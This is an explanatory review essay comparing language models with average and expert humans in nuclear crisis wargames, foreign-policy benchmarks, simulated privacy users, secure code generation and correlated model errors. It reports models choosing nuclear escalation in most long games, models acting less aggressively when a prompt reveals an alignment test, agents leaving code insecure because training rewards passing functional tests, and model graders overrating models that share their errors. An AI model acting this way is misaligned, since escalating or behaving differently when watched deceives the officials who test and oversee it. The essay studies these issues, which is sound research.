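If "a few" means three runs, and 95 per cent of all such games led to nuclear use, three in a row without it would happen about once in 8,000 attempts. The results suggest, then, that near-universal nuclear use is not a feature of every crisis game played by models. But if half of the games led to nuclear use, three runs in a row without it would still happen one time in eight, so the experiment is weak evidence about the actual rate.

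Two other observations support the idea that goals matter. The presidential priorities in the Taiwan game made GPT-4 less likely to hold fire. In Payne's games, at least one scenario included a line telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this line as a reason to press its advantage. A player whose only stated aim is to win has little reason to concede, so the models may have left concessions unused because they were following the rules of the game.

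The two explanations could also both be true. A goal might lead a model to look for ways to achieve it, and the model might draw those ways from the strategic literature. League and Dawson's third version does not rule this out, because people given the same goal might have used economic pressure or negotiation instead of nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson also disagree with Panda and Reddie about the definition of a wargame. They expect that people and AI systems will increasingly make strategic decisions together, so they want the definition to include games played by any kind of decision-maker. They accept that games played only by models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight.

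### Benchmarks for foreign and nuclear policy

Models are easier to compare on a benchmark, where they all answer the same questions, than in a handful of long games. The data company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, have built two benchmarks for national security. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 scenarios written by experts. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to escalate conflicts, while the Claude, GPT and Mistral models and the larger Llama tended to de-escalate them. The models recommended more escalation when they advised the United States, Britain or France than when they advised China.

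Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes the second benchmark, which appeared that December and concerns nuclear policy. Its 151 scenarios, also written by experts, cover crisis escalation, arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. Eight frontier models gave about 380,000 answers in total. On the escalation questions, where the options ranged from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 8 per cent of the time and others about 23 per cent.

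These rates describe single answers, while the 95 per cent in Payne's study describes whole games, so they can differ without contradicting each other. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two sides choosing in each, so a typical game contained about 31 choices. If every choice carried an independent 8 per cent chance of a nuclear option, about 92 per cent of games would contain at least one. This calculation doesn't reconcile the studies exactly, because choices within a game are not independent and the benchmark's nuclear options may include steps short of actual use. But it shows that a model that rarely recommends a nuclear option in a single answer could still choose one at some point in almost every long crisis.

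The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave five identical answers for only 43 per cent of prompts on average, from 25 per cent for the least consistent model to 72 per cent for the most consistent. The models were less erratic than the 43 per cent figure suggests, because a model that gives its preferred answer 84 per cent of the time will repeat it five times in a row on only about 42 per cent of questions. Still, an official who asks once cannot tell whether the answer is the usual one.

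Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Wording that pushed the models towards a nuclear strike had less effect than the country they advised. It changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the change was not statistically significant for five of the eight models. In the earlier benchmark, models recommended more escalation to the United States than to China, but that benchmark used older models and covered foreign policy more broadly.

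The difference between countries could come from stereotypes in the training text, or from a reasonable judgement that a weaker state depends more on its nuclear weapons. Scale AI cautions that the benchmark can't show whether such differences reflect bias or legitimate differences between scenarios. Answers from specialists on North Korea would help settle this. Experts wrote the questions, but Scale AI reports no human answers, so the results compare models only with one another, not with experts or the public.

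Scale AI recommends several practices for testing models on security questions that have no correct answer:

- Ask each question several times, because one answer can misrepresent a model's usual behaviour.
- Put the answer options in random order.
- Report results for each subject and scenario as well as overall averages.
- Change the country, the wording and the context to find out how much the answers depend on them.
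- Check whether a multiple-choice list leaves out answers that models would otherwise give.

The third practice matters because models that behaved alike in crisis escalation often differed on arms control or non-proliferation. The last addresses one difference between Payne's games and those of League and Dawson. It matters because a list of options may include moves that a model would not have generated itself, or omit the one it would have chosen. These practices make measurements more reliable, but they do not show whose behaviour a model reproduces. Scale AI adds that following them would not prove a model ready to inform national-security decisions.

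Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what makes a crisis difficult. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that tests for military use should recreate realistic conditions, with unreliable information and an adversary trying to hide its intentions.

### Strategists' writing and officials' conduct

In the legal experiments, models followed the formal reasons that judges write down and ignored the sympathy that influenced the judges' decisions. Models may behave similarly in nuclear crises. Strategists publish arguments about when a threat is credible, but much of what restrains officials, such as fear, doubt and domestic politics, goes unrecorded or stays secret for decades. A model trained on the published arguments might reason like a strategist and escalate when an official would hesitate.

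The games offer some support for this. The models in Payne's study discussed credibility, reputation and escalation in terms familiar from Schelling and Kahn, and they treated battlefield nuclear weapons as usable, as some Cold War literature does. League and Dawson found cruder imitation in a series of Napoleonic wargames, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seem to have repeated history instead of responding to the situation.

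But most of the benchmark's answers were not nuclear, and League and Dawson's players avoided war until one of them had an objective. Models that had simply absorbed a doctrine of coercion should have applied it in those cases too. A model can also use the vocabulary of deterrence to justify a choice it would have made anyway, so its language doesn't establish that strategic writing caused the decision.

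League and Dawson propose an inexpensive first test of their explanation. Researchers would use one model and one scenario, and vary whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose moves from a list or write their own. With 50 games for each of the four combinations, they could compare 100 games with a goal against 100 without one. The margin of error on the difference would be at most about 14 percentage points, so the experiment would easily detect an effect as large as the one in their trial runs.

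That design would not test the influence of training text, because the training text would be the same throughout. Researchers could examine this influence by rewriting the prompts in plain language, without the words "rungs", "resolve" or "credibility", while keeping the goals and options unchanged. If models escalate because the prompt resembles strategic writing, they should escalate less in the plain version.

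A stronger test would train one copy of an open model on classic works on coercion and another copy on an equal amount of text about restraint, such as declassified records of officials' private discussions. Such records are scarce. Payne puts the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis at 43 hours, or about 260,000 words, roughly a third of what his three models wrote in 21 games. If the two copies played differently when given identical goals, the training text would have to be part of the explanation.

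Neither experiment would show whether a model behaves more like an expert or an average person. Testing that would require untrained people, academic strategists and officials with crisis experience to play the same game as the models, with the same goals and options. Separating the strategists from the officials matters most, because the experts in the Taiwan game included both academics and people from government and the armed forces.

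Past crises could also be used to compare models with what officials actually did, although a model may already know how those crises ended. League and Dawson suggest starting with a scenario that follows the historical record exactly, then changing it step by step to find the point at which a model stops reciting what happened. Only decisions beyond that point would be evidence of how the model responds to a new crisis. But there has never been a nuclear exchange between great powers, so there is no record of how officials behave at the level of escalation that most of Payne's games reached.

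## Computer security: simulated users, generated code and expert skill

Researchers in computer security can compare models with people in several ways. They ask models to simulate ordinary users, who often accept risks for convenience, to write programs for customers who never mention security, and to recognise flaws as a specialist would. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

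### Simulated users

Some researchers have proposed testing products on simulated users to predict how real people will respond to a privacy notice or a request for data. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such simulations are realistic. Its benchmark, SP-ABCBench, contains 30 tests drawn from 15 earlier studies of people. Four tests concern attitudes, 11 behaviour in experiments, and 15 coherence, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk in sharing data. Twelve models answered as people whose demographics matched the original participants' as closely as possible.

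On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' average scores ranged from 50.4 for GPT-4.1 to 63.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Larger and newer models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4.1 Mini scored over 10 points more than the full GPT-4.1, and the GPT-5 models averaged less than 3 points more than the GPT-4.1 models. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer lowered its score slightly, from 60.0 to 59.1.

A score of 60 does not mean that a simulation is 60 per cent accurate, and the behaviour score is particularly easy to misread. It depends on a ratio, r, between how often people do something under two conditions. In one of the original experiments, people disclosed more sensitive information on a casual-looking website than on a professional-looking one, so r is the disclosure rate on the casual site divided by the rate on the professional site:

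Score = 50r, if r is between 0 and 1

Score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100), if r is between 1 and 100

Any ratio above 100 counts as 100. The table applies the formula to some invented results.

| Disclosure on casual site (%) | Disclosure on professional site (%) | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 70 | 50 | 1.4 | 54 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 75 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 63 | 95 |

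A simulation in which the website's appearance has no effect scores 50. If real people's disclosure rose from 50 to 70 per cent, a simulation that copied them exactly would score only 54, while one that exaggerated the effect many times over could score 95. For several tests, the paper's appendix describes a ratio closer to the published one as better, but the formula does not include the published ratio. For an experiment on how much control people have over their answers, the appendix reverses the two conditions, so an effect in the wrong direction would score higher.

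The abstract cites scores above 95 on some behaviour tests as examples of high alignment. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, those scores may instead come from simulated users who overreacted. The median behaviour score was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, so in roughly half the results the simulated users hardly reacted or reacted in the wrong direction.

The other scores are more informative because they use the human results. GPT-5 scored 96.7 on a coherence test, which means its correlations and similar figures differed from the published ones by less than 0.02 on average. Scores on the attitude tests averaged 65.9, equivalent to missing the human mean by about 0.7 standard deviations. GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its family, did best on attitudes, so there is evidence besides the flawed behaviour score that size does not guarantee realism.

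### Overcautious users

The simulated users often behaved more cautiously than people do. In one test, they signed up to a website and could give real or false details. Personas that described a general attitude to security gave false or partial details at least 99 times out of 100, whether or not the page linked to a privacy policy. Personas written for that particular scenario gave false details every time without the link and 21 times out of 100 with it. Li and colleagues describe this second result as close to the published effect, but it seems unlikely that every real visitor would give false details when the link was missing.

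Another test used a question about whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. Of 759 personas written for the test, 754 chose the highest answer, and only one mentioned not having a shredder. With the more general descriptions, 461 chose the highest answer and 125 mentioned practical obstacles. The personas written for the test therefore showed little variation in their answers, as simulated respondents often do in general surveys.

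Such caution does not show expertise. The models may be repeating common security advice, which many people know but do not follow, and the benchmark does not include answers from security professionals. Some personas also erred in the other direction, saying in answer after answer that they shared anything online without thinking about it.

Li and colleagues tried to correct the excess caution with a prompt based on bounded rationality, the theory that people decide with limited attention and information. They instructed the model to make quick, intuitive judgements and to weigh privacy against effort and convenience. Across four models, the average score rose by only 2.6 points. Scores rose by about 3 points on behaviour and coherence but fell by nearly 2 on attitudes, perhaps because people describe themselves in surveys as more careful than they are. With the new prompt, a persona that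 had claimed to be extremely motivated to protect its data gave a middling answer.

The prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. In a test that asked whether the user had ever shoplifted, the share of explanations that mentioned a "benefit" rose from 13 to 61 per cent. The share of simulated users who declined to disclose the theft also rose, from 79 to 90 per cent, although the prompt was supposed to make them less rigid.

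### Personas based on earlier privacy decisions

Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, had more success with personas based on each person's own answers. A model wrote several short descriptions of a person from some of their survey answers, and another model tried to reproduce those answers from each description. The researchers kept the most accurate description and used it to predict the person's other answers.

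One data set came from 1,737 people in Britain who had judged what a smart-home assistant may share, and with whom. Descriptions based on a person's other sharing decisions predicted new decisions with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for descriptions based on general attitudes to privacy and security. On a survey about biometric identification, the figures were 63 and 50 per cent. A person's stated concern about privacy is therefore a fairly poor guide to what they will agree to share, even when both come from the same survey.

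The 87 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the questions about the assistant were very similar to one another and the researchers left out neutral answers. On one question, 47 of 54 people thought it unacceptable to share their thermostat history with an entertainment service. The personas in an earlier test were right 50 times, three more than if they had always predicted "unacceptable". When people had to weigh a real benefit, as with sharing their sleeping hours with a fitness service, the personas were right for only 41 of 58 people.

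Descriptions of behaviour also go out of date. When Fawaz and colleagues used American survey answers about behaviour from 2014 to predict behaviour in 2023, the total variation distance from the real answers was 0.32, compared with 0.22 for descriptions based on the 2023 survey itself. Descriptions based on 2014 attitudes did better, at 0.19. The researchers suggest that attitudes change more slowly than habits with particular technologies. Recent decisions are the best evidence for an individual, but a simulation of a population may do better with attitudes if the only behavioural data are old.

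### Code written without a request for security

Customers who ask for a program usually describe what it should do and leave its security to the programmer. Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran an influential early test of how models handle that responsibility, using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports that the test covered 89 scenarios and that 40 per cent of Copilot's suggestions contained vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit.

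Current systems still write insecure code when nobody mentions security. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. They removed the code around each flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. The removed code was roughly a single function, one or more whole files, or a larger section of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether it withstood an attack.

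The six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote working code for 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4 to 25.1 per cent. A customer who checked only that the program worked would usually have accepted a vulnerable one. Some of the researchers are on Alibaba's Qwen team. The team's model was one of the six and had helped to write the tests, but it ranked in the middle.

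Other benchmarks give very different rates. *SecReason* (2026) found that 13.2 to 35.6 per cent of working code failed security tests on CWEval, a benchmark of short programs. Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 prompts for security-sensitive code and judged 55.8 per cent of the results vulnerable. Their figure needs some caution because they founded the company that makes the tool they used to find the flaws, and the tool mathematically proved only about half of them.

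| Study | Code tested | Insecure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant scenarios | About 40 |
| *SecReason* | Working code on short tasks | 13–36 |
| Blain and Noiseux | All code written for security-sensitive prompts | 48–62 |
| Wu and colleagues | Working code for tasks based on past vulnerabilities | About 72–82 |

The rates differ partly because the tasks differ. Wu and colleagues chose places where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and favoured the harder cases. Their results show how agents handle dangerous tasks, but do not measure what share of everyday generated code is insecure.

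### Comparison with human programmers

None of the rates in the table shows whether models write code like an average programmer. People wrote the original code in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but by definition they failed on all 150 vulnerabilities. A fair comparison would need other programmers to attempt the same tasks without knowing about the flaws.

Studies of more ordinary code do offer a human baseline. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared large collections of functions written by people and by three models. In one programming language, 5.55 per cent of the human samples were vulnerable, compared with 5.72 per cent for the closest model. In Java, the human rate was 3.00 per cent, and all three models had higher rates. Leftover debugging code accounted for part of the gap, and one model left nine times as many instances as people did.

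Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) also found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the models' code in an earlier comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, although that code was generally simpler. These results suggest that generated code is somewhat less secure than the average human code in such collections. They cannot be generalised to the agents Wu and colleagues tested, which used different models and had much harder tasks.

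### Which flaws agents leave in

The agents avoided some kinds of flaw far more often than others. They wrote working, secure code in 34.3 per cent of attempts when the risk was a memory error, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for data. The usual defence is a check next to the code in question, which a careful programmer includes anyway. The rate fell to 0.7 per cent when the program had to avoid revealing private information. To prevent such leaks, a programmer has to work out who might misuse the program and what each person should be allowed to see, and the task description didn't include either.

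A capable agent can miss such a danger, as Kimi K3 did in one attempt to rebuild a service that imports data from uploaded files. It read 11 related files, wrote the code, and ran 33 checks of its own, finding and fixing a fault in how the code handled damaged files. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had chosen a standard file reader that lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program, which an attacker can abuse. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same reader.

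Security experts on the team examined 20 failures per model and found that the models tended to fail in different ways. Kimi K3 tended to implement only what the description specified. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Greater knowledge of existing software can make this literal imitation worse. The agents' code was also no less secure when they had to write more of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that existing code encourages an agent to fill a gap as the original programmer did, which would resemble Codex's tendency to write worse code after buggy examples.

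The six models often failed on the same tasks. The best single model produced a working, secure solution for 113 of the 450 tasks, and at least one model did so for 198, so combining models would help. But all six failed on the other 252 tasks (56 per cent). If they had failed independently at their measured rates, all six would have failed on only about 24 per cent of the tasks. These correlated errors limit the benefit of having one model check another's code.

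### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four of the models after adding one sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The table shows the share of tasks with working, secure code.

| Model | Without the request (%) | With the request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 22.0 | 37.6 |
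| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 19.1 |

Three of the models improved greatly, with almost no change in how often their code worked, so they must have had relevant knowledge that they did not use by default. Most tasks still ended without secure code, and the request hardly helped with protecting private information.

Tests of older models found smaller benefits. Blain and Noiseux tried a similar instruction with 50 prompts and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average share of vulnerable code fell only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent. *RealSec-bench* (2026) found no significant overall improvement from security prompts. The prompts helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, but the share of tasks for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working code fell from 16.2 to 9.5 per cent. Newer models may respond better to such requests, but the studies used different tasks, and the recent DeepSeek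 V4 Pro barely responded.

### Knowing about a flaw and avoiding it

More direct tests also show that models know more about secure programming than they apply. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, wrote 6,382 questions based on two established catalogues of rules for secure programming. Models scored far above chance, and those that scored higher also tended to write more secure code. But models were consistently worse at writing secure code than at answering the questions. Sometimes their programs ignored the relevant rule, and sometimes they appeared to follow it but applied it in a way that still allowed the attack.

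Blain and Noiseux asked models to review the security of 89 pieces of vulnerable code that the same models had written. The models recognised the problem in 70 of them (79 per cent), which is similar to the 70 per cent that Sun and colleagues found for coding agents reviewing their own work. However, Blain and Noiseux included only vulnerable code, so a model that criticised everything would have scored 100 per cent.

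Considering security while writing code does not reliably make the code secure either. In *SecReason*'s tests on CWEval, between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent of the insecure programs, depending on the model, came with reasoning that mentioned security. The models also tended to draft their code early in that reasoning, so a concern that arises later helps only if the model revises the draft.

None of this shows that a model has an expert's skill, because answering questions about known rules and spotting a flaw in a short program are easier than finding an unknown vulnerability in a large system and showing how to exploit it. Benchmarks such as CyberGym and ExploitGym test parts of that harder work by having agents reproduce a vulnerability or write an attack. Researchers would also need to know how security professionals perform on the same tasks before calling a result expert-level.

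A model with an expert's skill at finding flaws could still write insecure code. Someone looking for a vulnerability needs only one success and can often confirm it by running the attack. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 88 per cent. A programmer, however, has to get every security decision right. If a program requires ten such decisions and the programmer has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance that the whole program is secure is only about 35 per cent.

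Training can add to the problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents may neglect security because developers train them mainly to pass tests of whether code works. Under the formula for preference training, answers that receive the same reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. Suppose a model writes broken code 60 per cent of the time, working but insecure code 30 per cent of the time and working, secure code 10 per cent of the time. If both kinds of working code receive the same reward, training can eliminate nearly all the broken code, but 75 per cent of the working code will still be insecure.

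Human specialists may have a similar gap between the advice they give and the code they write under a deadline. Researchers could measure it by giving the same tasks to security professionals, ordinary programmers and models, once asking for secure code and once not. If the professionals wrote secure code unprompted and the models did so only on request, the two groups would differ in professional habit as well as in knowledge.

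## What the evidence means for giving models security decisions

One argument against letting language models make security decisions starts from the claim that they are average. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models reproduce typical human behaviour.
2. Good security decisions require expert judgement, which typical people lack.
3. Models should therefore not make security decisions.

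### Testing the premises

The first premise, that language models reproduce average rather than expert behaviour, is too general. Models given a short demographic description often produce something close to a group's typical answer. But a forecasting system has matched superforecasters, and several models followed the law more strictly than judges did. *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) argues, based on a review of 100 studies, that models are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning. However, a model that plans well in a game could still choose badly in a crisis.

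The idea that language models reproduce average human behaviour fits base models best, and the little evidence about how base models act in crises is discouraging. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises early simulations by Rivera and colleagues, in which models ran eight invented nations. GPT-4-Base, the only one of the five models not trained on human preferences, was the most escalatory and unpredictable. But one model can't establish a pattern, and base models follow instructions poorly, which could make their choices look erratic.

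The second premise combines skill with authority. Skill clearly matters in jobs such as detecting network intruders, where analysts often learn whether they were right. It is less clear that anyone has comparable skill in nuclear crises, where people get almost no feedback, and Tetlock found that political experts often forecast poorly. A president may know less about nuclear strategy than the advisers do, but has the authority to decide because voters can hold the president responsible. A model with excellent judgement would still lack that authority.

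Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require that the people who would otherwise decide do better than the model, and they may not. An average response to a cyberattack within a second could do more good than an expert response an hour later. But a model that matched experts on ordinary cases could still be too dangerous to trust if it failed badly on unusual ones. The stronger argument against delegation is that nobody has shown that models decide well in serious crises, and it applies whether models behave like average people, experts or neither.

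### Simulating, advising and acting alone

A model's purpose determines whether it should resemble people, and which people. Officials planning an evacuation might use a model to simulate the public and estimate how many people would ignore an order to leave. That model would need to reproduce the full range of ordinary behaviour, including mistakes.

A simulated adversary has to resemble a particular group of officials. The National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University used an AI system to play Russia in an Arctic wargame against people representing NATO members. According to NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the designers gave the system a weighted model of Russian priorities, institutions and limits on escalation. The system made Russia's decisions each turn and kept up effective pressure on the human players throughout the game.

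That is enough for training, where players mainly need a plausible and difficult opponent. Predicting what Russia would do is harder, because the weights express the designers' beliefs about Russia and the game's moves may only reflect those beliefs. Military organisations are still working out when such games are useful. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame, held that November partly to establish what the centre would require before using AI in its training and planning.

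An adviser needs to be accurate and to make different mistakes from the person it advises. Suppose an expert official and a model are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If they err independently, they disagree on 32 per cent of questions, which the official can then recheck, and are both wrong on only 4 per cent. A model that copied the official perfectly would be worthless to that official as a second opinion, because the two would never disagree and would both be wrong on 20 per cent of questions.

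A model that acts alone has to make good decisions in the situations it will face and stay within its orders and the law. It can do this without resembling anyone. Current models may fail to stay within the law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models against military doctrine on lawful and ethical conduct and reported systematic failures.

Human-like behaviour could still matter in a crisis, because each side interprets the other's moves by asking what a person in that position would mean by them. If a model moved its forces for reasons no human commander would have, the other side could expect an attack.

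### Human errors and consistent models

Defenders of delegation can argue that matching experts is the wrong standard, because experts make serious mistakes, particularly when they are tired or frightened. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach accepts that decision aids could in theory correct some human biases in nuclear command, but warns that recent work suggests they may also push leaders towards escalation.

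The reply depends on models being more consistent than people, and the evidence for that is poor. Models often changed their answers when Scale AI repeated an escalation question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the decision. A temperature near zero would remove most of the variation between runs but not the sensitivity to wording, so two officials who described the same crisis differently could still get different advice.

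Some apparent human errors may also be useful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the argument that an AI system programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Language models are not built on that assumption, so the example applies to them only loosely. It still shows that removing human hesitation from a decision does not always improve it.

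### Correlated errors

Consistency can be a weakness when several decision-makers share it. In the earlier example of five independent advisers, each right on 70 per cent of cases, the majority was right on about 84 per cent. That figure is the probability that at least three of the five are right:

P = Σ C(5, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 3, 4 and 5

Five human analysts can do better as a group than five copies of a model that is more accurate than any one of them. If the model is right 75 per cent of the time and all five copies err on the same cases, the copies together are still right only 75 per cent of the time.

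Real groups fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement. The table assumes that all five members are right or wrong together on some share of cases and independent on the rest.

| Cases on which all five succeed or fail together (%) | Majority of five analysts, each 70% accurate (%) | Majority of five models, each 75% accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 90 |
| 25 | 80 | 86 |
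| 50 | 77 | 82 |
| 75 | 73 | 79 |
| 100 | 70 | 75 |

Analysts aren't fully independent either, since they often attend the same schools and read the same intelligence reports. If they succeed or fail together on more than about 63 per cent of cases, even five identical copies of the model do better than the analysts. The argument against the models therefore depends on how much more the models share errors than the analysts they would replace.

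Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying models from several suppliers may therefore give less protection against shared errors as the models improve.

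Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers would tempt people too. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the agreement among the best models, since models that answer correctly are all marked as making the same mistake when the key is wrong. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often human experts share mistakes on these questions.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter measure on 38 models, including GPT-5.6. They compared how often two models gave the same wrong answer with the rate expected from each model's overall error rate and the appeal of each question's wrong answers:

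κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. To find out which pairs are safer, the researchers also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, since texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. Across ten benchmarks, κ averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs by this measure and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models therefore roughly halved the excess agreement but did not eliminate it.

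Similarity of meaning alone did not predict shared errors, since κ was about 0.14 for both the most and the least similar pairs. So even if two models express different views, an official can't conclude that they will fail independently. Even the compression measure predicted shared errors only weakly, with a correlation of −0.216 after controlling for the models' ability and similarity of meaning.

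When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time but made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right on about 98 per cent of questions.

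The same paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answer doesn't follow from the result it stresses, which is that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. If each question had four options and 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Different models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. An official who asks several models for ways out of a crisis may get much the same list from each.

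Using a second model to check the first has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. A flaw in a model that every command uses can also affect all of them on the same day, whereas one general's misjudgement affects one command. An adversary who obtains a copy of the model can look for such flaws in advance.

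### Rare cases

Typical behaviour is least reliable as a guide in rare situations. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 warnings of an attack are false. Someone who always answers "false alarm" is almost always right but misses the real attack, which the warning system exists to detect. Treating every warning as real would be far worse, so the decision depends on noticing how a real warning differs from a false one. Training on text prediction doesn't prevent a model from learning to do that, but there are few examples to learn from.

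Models also have rare failures of their own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that most of the models in the simulations by Rivera and colleagues occasionally took violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones. It cites similar results for 12 later models, including o1 and o3-mini, and states that no method exists to verify that a model won't make a catastrophically escalatory decision.

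Testing can put an upper bound on the likely rate of such failures, but a low bound requires many tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). After passing 300 tests out of 300, it might still fail once in 100 cases. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and all of them have to resemble the real crisis.

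Models may also behave differently when a prompt reveals that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when the prompt said it was testing their alignment, meaning whether their values match human ones. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. An explicit announcement is an unusually strong hint, and the study did not test subtler ones. Still, if a ministry tells a model what it is testing, the model could easily be more aggressive in use than it was in the test.

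### Deference to machine advice

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can recognise and reject bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from nine countries who had attended university and had taken the same test three years earlier.

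Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation themselves.

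When the AI system's advice was wrong in those rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and members of the public 18.2 per cent. The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower, apparently because they also count rounds with correct advice. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way.

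The result is encouraging about training, but the two groups weren't equally good at the task. The public scored only 52 per cent in the practice rounds, about what guessing would achieve, while the cadets scored 77 per cent. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The difference in the result remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, though other differences between the groups could still explain it. The cadets also weren't serving officers, and judging pictures in a survey is much easier than judging a radar track in combat.

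Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to accept as a measure of aversion. For the cadets, it is 229 of 516 trials. Only about half of the 516 can have included correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right and did not need to change.

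People who know a little about AI can defer to it more than people who know less. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make some officers more deferential, although the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

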